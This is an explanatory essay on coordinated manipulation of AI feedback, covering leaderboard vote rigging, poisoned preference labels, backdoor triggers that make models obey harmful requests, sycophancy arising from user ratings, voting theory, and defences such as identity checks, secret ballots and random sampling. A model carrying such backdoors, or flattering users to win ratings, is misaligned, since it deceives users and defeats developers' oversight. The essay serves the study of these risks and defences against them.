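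In simulations by Min and colleagues based on about 1.7 million votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank on a leaderboard. In one demonstration, a small model rose one place over about 27,000 ordinary new votes and 15 places with rigging. Min and colleagues tested only leaderboards, but the finding may also matter for training. A reward model uses the same network to score every answer, so a group's labels on one topic could plausibly affect scores on another.

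Careless voting can also move a model a few places in a ranking, so a shift of that size is weak evidence of coordinated rigging. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tracked three models in a smaller set of 55,000 votes. When 10% of the votes were adversarial, each model rose by at least four places, and one went from 36th to 29th. When 10% were random instead, that same model fell by five places and another rose by five.

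### Choosing what to rate

A bloc can also gain influence by concentrating its ratings on one topic. Suppose 1,000 users each rate ten chatbot answers. A group of 20 who care about a particular medical treatment spend all their ratings on it, while only 1% of the other 980 users' ratings concern it. The group supplies 200 ratings on the treatment and everyone else supplies 98, so the group provides 2% of all ratings but 67% of those on the treatment. This can happen even if every rating is honest, every account belongs to a different person, and everyone rates the same number of answers.

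A limit on the number of ratings per person does not prevent this, because the group has stayed within it. The developer could limit each person's ratings on a topic, but would then have to decide what counts as one topic. A per-topic limit would also reduce the influence of people who rate medical answers because they are doctors.

Coordinated raters can target particular items wherever contributors choose what to rate. Raters on Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, choose which notes to judge, and *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated raters could manipulate the core of its algorithm. Chatbot Arena selects models at random, which makes targeting harder, but it shows new models more often. In a sample of 100 comparisons, Zhao and colleagues found that 20% of the answers came from a family of models that its developer released two days later.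 A developer that knows when its model will appear frequently can vote at that time.

### Poisoned preferences and user feedback

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how a model behaves. Many experiments on it involve a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The results apply to both a single attacker and a bloc, because either can submit the same examples, but a bloc can submit more of them without any one account looking unusually active.

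In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could teach a model falsehoods using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. Such a user cannot write the model's answers, so the model has to produce the false statement first. The simulated attacker used prompts that drew out the statement some of the time and upvoted it when it appeared. The researchers then trained the model on this feedback mixed with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B.

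To find an upper limit on the attack's effect, the researchers first poisoned 10% of the 2,000 training examples directly, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would probably have missed the problem. The attack limited to prompts and votes also implanted invented facts and false financial news, and it made the model more likely to write insecure code.

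These experiments show that feedback can change what a model presents as fact as well as its tone. They are less informative about how easily one person could do this to a popular chatbot. In the upper-limit test, the attacker's 200 examples were a tenth of the training set. An attacker who needed the same share of a million ratings would have to supply 100,000.

Paid labellers usually cannot choose the prompts, so a dishonest one can only mark the worse answer as better, but even this can be effective. *RankPoison*, a 2024 attack described in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), used flipped labels to make a model write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. *SAFER* (2025) cites another 2024 experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor. That model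 was trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference labels without fitting a separate reward model.

An attack's effect depends on which labels are flipped as well as how many. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the fewest flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. Given one malicious dataset, its method can find another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. A developer who bases risk estimates on careless or randomly dishonest labellers may therefore underestimate the danger from a group that plans its labels together.

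A more reassuring theoretical result is a 2025 proof, mentioned in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), that an attacker who adds new examples to a fixed set of preferences may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF. But the same paper also mentions a 2026 attack that flips a small, carefully selected subset of the existing labels. Such an attack is not straightforward to plan, because a choice between two answers affects the final policy less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward would (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026). These results give no single percentage of bad labels that a developer can safely ignore, because the threshold depends on what the attacker can alter and on whether they want a backdoor or a general change in behaviour.

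### Whether a larger pool dilutes an attack

A small group can matter just as much when the amount of training data grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this for some backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

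The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern also held when the researchers trained an existing model further, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger.

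A further experiment came closer to how developers shape a model's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in a smaller set of tests GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But the experiment did not test RLHF, because the models were trained on example answers rather than comparisons between answers.

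Hillel and colleagues cite this work to suggest that larger datasets may not make it harder to manipulate a model through user feedback. That may hold for only some of an attacker's goals. Clean data contains no examples of how to respond to a secret trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict the attacker's examples. But when contributors disagree about an ordinary question, each honest label for the other side does contradict the bloc's labels.

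In the Borda example, if the pool grows from 100 evaluators to 1,000 and opinion divides in the same way, the minority needs 101 false ballots instead of 11. With 10,000 evaluators, it needs 1,001. The bloc has to grow with the pool, staying slightly above 10% of it.

Most of what a real bloc might want probably lies between these cases. Many users will rate answers about a well-known political dispute, so a small group would meet plenty of opposition, but hardly anyone will rate answers about an obscure company, so a few hundred coordinated ratings might meet almost no opposition. If so, collecting more feedback would protect popular questions much better than neglected ones, unless the developer sought ratings on the neglected ones.

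Later training can weaken an attack. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a rate that varied with how they had introduced it. A developer who regularly retrains on new feedback might therefore reduce a bloc's influence, though a bloc that is still active can keep adding to that feedback.

### Simulated attacks and real ones

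Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations or from models that researchers trained for their experiments. The two studies that used 1.7 million leaderboard votes added rigged votes only to a copy of the voting record.

Zhao and colleagues tested the live Chatbot Arena on 13 October 2024. They used a program to submit 100 prompts and vote on the answers, and they got past the site's bot protection. They recorded every vote as a tie to avoid promoting any model. The test showed that automated votes could get in, but not whether the site would have caught a larger campaign before it changed the ranking. Chatbot Arena has since worked with Huang and colleagues on stronger defences, and said in their January 2025 paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard.

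None of these studies documents a real bloc that captured a deployed model through its feedback. But if enough people separately upvote answers that please them, training can reward sycophancy without anyone planning it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI disclosure about it as a risk of learning from user ratings.

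The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see the feedback that companies train on. If a chatbot began to recommend one firm's products unusually often, the cause might be a coordinated group, the text the model first learned from, a decision by the developer, or the honest opinions of many customers. Only someone with access to the ratings and the accounts behind them could begin to tell which.

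## What no aggregation rule can guarantee

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that nearly every voting rule with three or more possible winners, including the Borda count, can reward voters for submitting false rankings. Their theorem limits what any method of training on many people's preferences can achieve, though less severely than it first appears.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

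Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance or payments, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order. If the rule is strategyproof, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite wins whatever the others report. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives combining preferences during training as an example of where this result applies.

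Relaxing any one of the conditions can allow other rules. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, so a developer could discard all but two answers beforehand, at the risk of discarding the one everybody likes best. Strategyproof rules also exist when preferences are single-peaked. A rule can also charge people for the losses their reports impose on others, which makes honest reporting their best strategy and still selects the option with the highest total value. But Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical for RLHF.

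The theorem proves that a voter can gain by lying in some election, but not how much. Berker and colleagues extend it using their measure of how many extra honest ballots a lie is worth. They consider every rule that treats voters equally and lets each option win in some election. With m options, no such rule can keep the value of a lie below m − 2 honest ballots for electorates of every size. The Borda count's figure is m − 2, so no such rule offers a better guarantee by this measure. Even so, with ten options, a lie can sometimes help a voter more than seven extra honest ballots would.

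### Rules that use chance

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so its developer doesn't have to choose a single winner. In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use rankings and chance. He showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over unilateral rules, which depend on only one person's ballot, and duple rules, under which only two options can win.

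Suppose the rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first. A duple rule fails when everyone's first choice is outside its pair. A unilateral rule uses only one person's ballot, and since everyone else might share that person's favourite, it must always pick it. The only possibility left is random dictatorship, which draws one contributor at random, with probability equal to their weight, and picks that contributor's favourite. If 20 of 1,000 equally weighted contributors favour an answer, the model gives it 2% of the time.

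Nobody gains by lying alone under random dictatorship. A contributor's ballot matters only if the lottery draws it, and then she gets whatever she named, so she should name her favourite. But the rule ignores second choices, so an answer that everyone ranks second never appears, even if people like it almost as much as their favourites.

Gibbard's result doesn't cover rules that use scores to measure how strongly people feel. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, noted that nobody had fully described the strategyproof rules of this kind, and the problem is still open in 2026.

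### The 1/k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues used these theorems to estimate how much welfare RLHF loses when it is made strategyproof, measuring welfare as the average reward that labellers get from the trained model. They found that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited labels from each person.

The proof starts by turning an election into a training problem with a single prompt. Each option becomes an answer, and each voter becomes a labeller. Every answer has its own feature, so labellers can rank the answers in any order. A labeller's reward is 1 for her favourite, slightly less than 1 for her second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training method for these problems would also give a strategyproof voting rule, since you could hold an election by running the method and electing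 the option whose answer it selects.

If the method doesn't use chance, the theorem leaves two possibilities. The first is that the method always chooses one labeller's favourite answer. Suppose she values answer 1 at 1 and answer 2 at 0.99, while nine other labellers each value answer 2 at 1 and answer 1 at almost 0. The method chooses answer 1, with a total value of about 1, although answer 2 has a total value of 9.99. It therefore achieves about a tenth of the best possible welfare. The second possibility is that the method only chooses between two fixed answers. If everyone wants a third answer and cares little for those two, the method achieves almost none of the best possible welfare.

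In their proof for methods that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues give every labeller a different favourite but the same second choice. With ten labellers who value it at 0.99, the shared second choice is worth 9.9 in total, and each favourite about 1. Random dictatorship never selects the shared choice, so it again achieves about a tenth of the best welfare. A duple rule might include the shared choice, but the proof allows so many second choices that duple rules will almost always miss at least one.

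This part of the proof has a gap, because it treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship. As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out, a rule that tosses a coin between one voter's top two options is also unilateral and strategyproof. A method that drew a labeller at random and then tossed that coin would select the shared second choice half the time. In the example with ten labellers, it would achieve about 55% of the best possible welfare.

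*Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) gives a different argument for the same bound. Suppose there are ten labellers and ten answers, and each labeller wants a different answer and is indifferent among the rest. At least one answer must appear at most a tenth of the time. Now suppose the labeller who wants that answer cares about it a million times more than anyone else cares about theirs. A strategyproof method can't give her answer more often for this reason, because labellers with mild preferences would then claim to have strong ones. Her answer still appears at most a tenth of the time, although it now accounts for nearly all the available welfare.

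A coalition can consist of one person, so a method that prevents every coalition from gaining by lying is also strategyproof, and the same bound applies to it.

### What the worst case leaves out

The bound describes the worst possible set of preferences, so actual losses may be smaller. For example, random dictatorship loses nothing if all the labellers have the same favourite. In the examples above, the labellers disagree strongly about their favourites, and either nearly everyone likes a compromise or one person cares far more than the rest.

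For methods that use chance, the bound also requires at least as many possible answers as labellers. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* notes that a rule can ignore the labellers and pick one of m answers at random, which secures at least 1/m of the best welfare as long as nobody's values are negative. With 1,000 labellers and four possible answers, this guarantees at least a quarter of the best welfare rather than a thousandth.

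The worst case also improves if everyone has the same amount at stake. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen rescale each voter's values so that the favourite option is worth 1 and the least-liked is worth 0. A majority vote between two options then loses no welfare. With three options and many voters, random dictatorship keeps about half of the best welfare in the worst case, and the best strategyproof rule based on rankings keeps between 61.6% and 64.1%. But rescaling would treat a low-income student's need to hear about the Pell Grant and another user's mild boredom with it as equally strong.

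The guarantees weaken as the number of options grows. For m options, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a strategyproof rule that always keeps at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the best possible welfare, which is 0.037% when m is 10,000. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) improved the guarantee to the order of 1/m^(2/3). Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen had already shown that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can have a guarantee that shrinks more slowly than that. A chatbot usually has far more than 10,000 possible answers to a prompt, so worst-case guarantees are of little use unless the developer first narrows the options.

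The proofs also assume that people's preferences can take any form, and they require that no one can gain anything by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by relaxing both conditions. Their median-based method leaves only a small incentive to lie.

### Voting on one query at a time

Another way to avoid the worst case is to make stronger assumptions about what people want. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues treat a model's behaviour as a long list of queries, each offering a choice between two answers. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that people's utilities are linear in known features of the answers. The benefit that person n gets from the model, compared with tossing a coin on every query, is then

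U(n) = sum over queries z of q(z) × d(n, z) × (p(z) − ½).

Here q(z) is how often query z comes up, d(n, z) is how much more person n values the first answer than the second, and p(z) is the probability that the model gives the first answer.

Under voting by issues, people vote for one of the two answers to each query. The developer can use any rule under which another vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely and a unanimous choice always wins. Majority voting on each query meets both conditions, as does random dictatorship, which gives each answer a probability equal to its weighted share of the vote.

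Every such rule is strategyproof. A person's vote on one query affects only one term of the sum, and an honest vote makes that term as large as that person can make it, so no combination of false votes does better. People also can't gain by exaggerating, because a vote records only which answer they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which assumes that people may rank the possible outcomes in any order. In this model an outcome is the chatbot's behaviour across all queries, and which answer a person prefers for one query doesn't depend on how the chatbot answers the others. That excludes many rankings, including those of a user who doesn't mind whether medical advice is cautious or bold as long as it is consistent.

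The 1/k argument depends on cases where labellers miss out on an answer that nearly all of them like because it is nobody's favourite. There is no such compromise when each query has only two answers, but a vote still ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose 90 people prefer the first answer by 1 point each and 10 people prefer the second by 10 points each. The second answer is worth 10 points more in total, but majority voting never chooses it, and random dictatorship chooses it only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

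Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases, the share of the best possible welfare that random dictatorship achieves can fall arbitrarily close to zero. This result isn't directly comparable to the 1/k figure, because they measure welfare as an improvement over a coin toss.

They also calculated the loss for four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in each, because these datasets didn't contain the extreme pattern in the proof. Even so, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot dataset did worse than they would have with a coin toss. The researchers fitted preferences to choices people had already made, so the results show the welfare lost under honest voting but not how people would behave if they could influence a model.

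Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model with fixed parameters can give everyone the same expected benefit as random dictatorship, exactly or as nearly as the developer likes, so the developer wouldn't need to hold a lottery for each user. But the developer must set each person's weight before seeing any votes. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, ordinary RLHF becomes a form of voting by issues in which a person's weight on a query is their share of the labels for it. When users choose what to rate, a bloc can increase its weight on the queries it cares about, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

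### Lying together

A rule that gives no individual a reason to lie can still reward two people for lying together. Suppose A, B and D each have a weight of one third under random dictatorship. They value four answers as follows.

| Contributor | A's favourite | B's favourite | D's favourite | Compromise C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

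If everyone is honest, each of the three favourites appears a third of the time and C never does. A and B can instead agree to name C as their favourite. The next table shows each person's expected value.

| Contributor | All honest | Only A names C | A and B both name C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.33 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| B | 3.33 | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| D | 7.33 | 5.33 | 3.33 |

If A alone names C, A does worse, which is consistent with strategyproofness. But if A and B both name C, the expected utility of each rises from 10/3 to 6, so random dictatorship isn't group-strategyproof. D's expected utility falls from 22/3 to 10/3. D's favourite is still chosen a third of the time, but D no longer benefits from A's and B's honest votes.

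A and B control two-thirds of the probability whether or not they coordinate. Random dictatorship therefore limits how often a group can get the model to give a chosen answer, but not how much its members can gain or harm others. It is also debatable whether the agreement between A and B is harmful, since it raises the total value from 14 to about 15.3 and many people would call it a reasonable compromise.

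The agreement is also fragile, because each voter can gain by breaking it if the other keeps to it. If B names C as agreed, A can get 6.33 by naming her real favourite but only 6 by naming C. The two voters need to trust each other or be able to check each other's votes, so a secret ballot would make such agreements harder to enforce.

The same problem arises whenever at least two people have some weight, because both may like a compromise almost as much as their own favourites. Together with Gibbard's theorem, this implies that if there are at least three options and preferences can take any form, the only ranking-based rules that always respect a unanimous favourite and prevent all joint lies are dictatorships.

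Voting by issues has a similar weakness, because people can trade votes across queries. Suppose A prefers "yes" by 10 points on one query and B prefers "no" by 1 point, and their preferences are reversed on another, equally common query. If both vote "yes" on both queries and each has a weight of one third, the probability of "yes" rises by a third on each query. Each gains 10/3 on the query they care more about and loses 1/3 on the other, whatever D wanted.

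### The majority game

Coalitions can also prevent any result from being stable. As Buterin explains, when people act separately, a game with a finite number of choices always has at least one equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing course alone, though players may have to choose at random. When people can form coalitions, many games have no stable outcome, because some coalition could always gain by changing course together.

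His main example is the majority game from earlier, in which three people kept breaking agreements over a prize that any two of them could seize. No division is stable with more players either, because some player always has a share of the prize, and all the others together form a majority that can take that share and split it among themselves.

A bare majority is no safer. If 100 local businesses vote on how often a chatbot should recommend each of them, 51 can agree to divide all the recommendations among themselves. The 49 left out can then offer two of the 51 larger shares and form a new majority. The businesses this excludes can make offers of their own.

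A majority can be unstable even when there is no prize to divide. The majorities among the 23 voters in the earlier example form a cycle, so whichever answer wins, some majority prefers another and has enough votes to get it. The final result may therefore depend on which group organised last before the developer stopped collecting votes.

A simple majority rule can't guarantee stability when people are bargaining over something they can divide. It can still be stable in practice, because building a coalition takes effort, people may not trust the offers they receive, and many questions have an answer that most people sincerely prefer to any alternative. Random dictatorship reduces what a coalition can win, because a coalition with 51% of the weight controls 51% of the probability instead of all of it. But the model will then sometimes give answers that most people oppose.

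Buterin sees two ways around the problem. One is to use only mechanisms that still work when people collude. For example, a website could let anyone vote on posts and have a trusted panel review a small random sample. The site would reward voters who agreed with the panel and fine those who disagreed, so a coalition that promoted bad posts would risk losing money. But as Buterin acknowledges, this only extends the judgment of an already trusted panel to posts it doesn't review. If a developer trained a model this way, contributors would be predicting the panel's views instead of expressing their own. The other way is to make collusion harder by checking that each account belongs to a different person and making votes hard to buy.

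## Checking who contributes and making votes hard to buy

Besides checking identities and keeping votes secret, a developer can make collusion harder by choosing contributors at random. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from online voting and cryptocurrency projects, not from trained models.

### Why a system needs to know who is who

Buterin argues that a system that ignores identity can't favour many small contributors without also favouring one rich person who poses as many. Suppose a blog is worth a little to each of 10,000 readers, and a fund pays its author $1 whenever a reader clicks to support it. A click must cost the reader much less than $1, because each reader gets only a small part of the benefit. If a click costs 5 cents, the readers spend $500 in total and the author receives $10,000. But a rich person can also turn $500 into $10,000 by opening 10,000 accounts and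 using them all to support his own blog. The fund has to pay him, because his clicks look the same as the readers'.

The argument depends on people not paying much more than they personally gain. Buterin acknowledges that extremely altruistic readers might. The fund could then charge them nearly $1 a click, which would leave an impostor almost no profit. This matters less for chatbot feedback, because anyone can rate an answer in a few seconds.

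It also assumes that fake accounts cost as little as real ones. A developer could charge for each rating, but a price high enough to deter manipulation would drive away nearly all honest users first. Suppose it takes 3,000 ratings to change which accounting software a chatbot recommends. At $1 each, the software's maker might pay the $3,000, while an ordinary user who gains a few cents from better advice would stop rating.

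An impostor must also be able to collect the benefit. The fake blogger pays himself, but nobody receives money when a shared model's answer changes. The attack is therefore only worthwhile for someone with a large stake in that answer, so the argument is weak for most questions but fairly strong for those a company or government would spend money to influence.

Most companies have some information about who their users are, such as payment details, devices and account age. These serve as rough identity checks, but they help only to the extent that they are expensive to fake.

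A system can avoid identity checks by weighting people by how much money they put in. Buterin concedes that people then gain nothing by splitting their money among many accounts. But rich people have the most influence from the start. Quadratic pricing, which makes each extra vote cost more than the last, does need identity checks, because a buyer can avoid the rising price by using several accounts.

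### Proof of personhood and the Idena experiment

Buterin doubts that government documents would be a secure enough way to check identity if influence were valuable, because criminals already deal in false identities and hostile governments could produce millions of fake passports.

Proof of personhood is an alternative that aims to give each living person one account, often without asking for a name. World ID, the largest such scheme, scans people's irises. Another, Proof of Humanity, requires newcomers to submit a video, pay a deposit and have an existing member vouch for them. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied a third scheme, Idena, from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena is a blockchain, a public record that its users' computers maintain together, and it promised each verified person one vote and an equal reward.

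Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's participants logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Bots failed to create fake accounts during the study period, although Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that newer AI models might solve such puzzles. Because everyone took the test at once, one person could not easily take it many times, though a few unusually quick people may have managed two or three accounts.

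Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's private key (the secret code that controls it) could withdraw that money, which closed the account. The seller could therefore take a buyer's money and immediately close the account. World ID has had more trouble with sales, and Ohlhaver and colleagues cite allegations that an account once sold for $30. At that price, 3,000 verified accounts would cost $90,000, which some companies would pay.

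On Idena, operators began to hire people instead of buying accounts. Groups of accounts sent their earnings to the same address at the same time, and modified copies of the software hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to take the tests or find others to take them. Rewards of roughly $2 to $14 per round were enough for the operator to pay people in Russia or Indonesia and still profit. Idena put warnings on its test pages, but they had little effect.

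In March 2021 Idena allowed accounts to join pools openly, hoping to expose the hidden ones. This also made pools cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, which peaked at 15,778 accounts.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They found signs in every pool that the operator held members' private keys, such as many accounts joining or closing one after another. Transfers between pools suggested that some shared an operator, so the researchers counted 23 separate entities, less than 0.6% of the entities on the network. The table shows approximate shares in May 2022. The two bottom rows are part of the large pools.

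| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| People with accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |
| Pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 entities | at least 40% | 48% |
| The three largest entities | 19% | 24% |

The transactions are public, but they don't show whether members understood the arrangement, because people who willingly trusted an operator with their keys would leave the same pattern. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they found nobody advertising such a service or complaining that an operator had cheated them. Two operators, who controlled about 14% of accounts, also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, though the findings are unfavorable to the project.

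The operators did not gain a matching share of the votes, because Idena gave each openly declared pool a single vote. In May 2022, the large pools had about 2.4% of the votes and people outside pools had about 89%. An operator could have split up a pool and recovered its votes after three rounds, but staying together saved money, and the researchers saw nobody split one up. A developer who gave every verified labeller equal weight would not have the protection of the one-vote rule.

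Idena shows that different people can still act as a bloc. Nearly every account had a real person behind it, but many of those people were not making their own decisions. Similarly, a labelling company could check every worker's passport and still miss someone paying 500 of them to prefer certain answers.

Ohlhaver and colleagues go further and argue that people who get their information from the same sources can also act as one, without agreeing to. This is a much looser sense of control, because a newspaper's readers can disagree with it, while a puzzle solver who has never seen her private key cannot vote against the operator's wishes.

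### Costs to privacy and access

Identity checks can shut out legitimate contributors. Buterin points out that institutions can deny documents to marginalised communities. Idena held its tests at the same moment worldwide, which suited some time zones much better than others. The tests also disadvantaged anyone without a reliable internet connection.

Biometric checks create a lasting privacy risk, because people can't replace their irises or fingerprints after a leak. World ID tries to reduce the risk by storing a code derived from the iris instead of the scan. Another risk is that a shared model's developer will keep a record linking real people to the answers they prefer about religion, sex or politics.

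A check that perfectly limited each person to one identity might not even be desirable. Someone with only one possible identity is in serious trouble if a thief takes it or an abuser forces her to hand it over. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore see some merit in making a second account much harder to get than the first, but not impossible.

### Making votes impossible to prove

People who pass every identity check can still sell their votes. *Coordination, Good and Bad* argues for blocking such sales whatever the buyer wants, because the designer of a voting system can't know in advance which party deserves to win. The designer does know that honest voting works reasonably well and that a free market in votes soon gives power to the rich.

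A secret ballot makes buying votes risky because, as Daian, Kell and colleagues put it in *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), a voter can drink the buyer's beer and then vote however she likes. Some electronic voting systems weakened this protection by giving voters a receipt that proved how they had voted. The cryptographers Benaloh and Tuinstra responded by defining receipt-freeness, which means a voter can't prove how she voted even if she wants to. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson later showed that receipt-freeness alone doesn't prevent all bribery and coercion, and defined a stricter standard called coercion resistance.

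In 2019 Buterin proposed minimal anti-collusion infrastructure (MACI), a way to run online votes that people can't prove to a buyer. Each voter has a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that lets others check the signature. The system works as follows:

1. A public registry lists the public key of every eligible voter. Each voter pays a deposit, which anyone who obtains her private key can take.
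2. During the vote, people post encrypted messages to a public record, and only the operator can read them. A message contains either a vote or a request to replace the voter's key, signed with her current key.
3. After voting closes, the operator reads the messages in order and ignores any signed with a key that the voter had already replaced. Each person's last valid vote counts.
4. The operator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the operator followed the rules without revealing anyone's vote.

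Suppose Bob pays Alice to vote yes. She secretly replaces her key, signs a yes vote with the old key and shows it to Bob. He can confirm that she sent it, but he can't tell whether it counted, because he can't read her request to change keys. She then votes no with her new key. Since Bob knows she can do this, he has little reason to pay. He could demand her private key instead, but she might replace it before he used it, and she would risk losing her deposit to him by handing it over.

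Voters have to trust the operator to keep their votes secret. A corrupt operator could tell Bob how Alice voted, and Bob could then pay for votes with confidence. But the operator can't hide messages already on the public record, or falsify the result without failing the proof. Several organisations could share the operator's job so that no single one could read the votes.

MACI also depends on voters controlling their own keys from the start, which many of Idena's participants never did. Buterin suggests handing out the first keys in person, on cards, and having people replace them immediately. But Daian and colleagues describe how a voter could still use secure hardware to prove to a buyer that her key will only be used to vote one way. This attack works no matter how carefully the system has checked her identity.

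Some buyers don't need proof of individual votes. Bob could promise every member of a club $20 if "yes" wins, then wait for the result. Buterin acknowledges that friends who trust one another can also sit on the same couch and vote together. He expects secrecy to reduce collusion to a manageable level, but he offers no measurements. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that blocking sales online may encourage cheaper ones offline, much as Idena's barriers to selling accounts led operators to hire people.

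### Secret preference labels

Buterin and Daian and colleagues write about votes, so applying their ideas to preference labels takes some guesswork. The closest equivalent of changing a key might be to let labellers privately revise any label until the batch closes, and count only the final version. A labeller could still send a buyer a screenshot, but the buyer couldn't tell whether the label was changed afterwards.

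Publishing the data could undo this protection. OpenAI, for example, released a dataset of the public's input to its 2025 survey. Each prompt had four answers, which can be ranked in 24 ways. A buyer who cared about one prompt could tell each seller how to rank the answers to four others, giving each seller a different one of the 331,776 possible combinations. If a dataset showed all of one person's rankings together, the buyer could find the seller's combination and check the ranking he had paid for. Written comments would make this easier, since the buyer and seller could agree on an unusual phrase.

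A developer could separate each person's answers from one another before publishing them, or publish only totals. Either step would make it harder for outside researchers to look for blocs.

Secrecy also makes quality control harder. To find careless labellers, a vendor or developer has to see who chose what. A supervisor with that information, like MACI's operator, could confirm to a buyer that labellers made the choices they were paid to make. Contributors would also have to trust the developer to use their labels properly. Proving that a company had trained a large model on exactly the labels it received would take far more computation than proving that it had counted some votes correctly.

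### Choosing contributors at random

Members of a bloc can't choose to be part of a random sample. Suppose 2,000 of a chatbot's million users form a bloc. If the developer opens a survey to everyone and 1,000 other users respond, the bloc can provide two-thirds of the responses. If the developer instead invites 1,000 users at random, only about two will belong to the bloc. Community Notes also uses sampling for some of its ratings.

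Random sampling still requires identity checks. If a tenth of the accounts on the developer's list are fake, about a tenth of the sample will be fake. The developer also has to sample people rather than conversations. If a chatbot asks for feedback in randomly chosen conversations, members of a bloc can raise their chances of being asked by starting more conversations.

Refusals can weaken the protection. If a bloc makes up 2% of the population and all its members accept an invitation, but only one in ten other people do, the bloc makes up about 17% of the participants. Balancing the sample by age or income can correct this only if the bloc differs from everyone else in age or income.

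Bribery also becomes more attractive, because when 1,000 people represent a million, each participant's vote counts for 1,000 users. So a developer would want to keep the votes secret, and preferably the participants' names as well.

Recent public-input exercises for AI models have invited participants rather than drawing them at random from the population. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. It sought a representative sample of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. OpenAI's 2025 survey required participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria introduced selection bias. It also chose the prompts in advance, so participants could not concentrate their rankings on a favourite topic.

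Finding a representative group is difficult even without an attack. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams funded to test ways of involving the public. Some found that people recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behaved. Most had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited digital access. The original call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI*, listed manipulation by special interest groups as a risk, but the lessons published afterwards are mostly about recruitment and disagreement.

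Other proposals would give randomly chosen citizens more formal power. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies.

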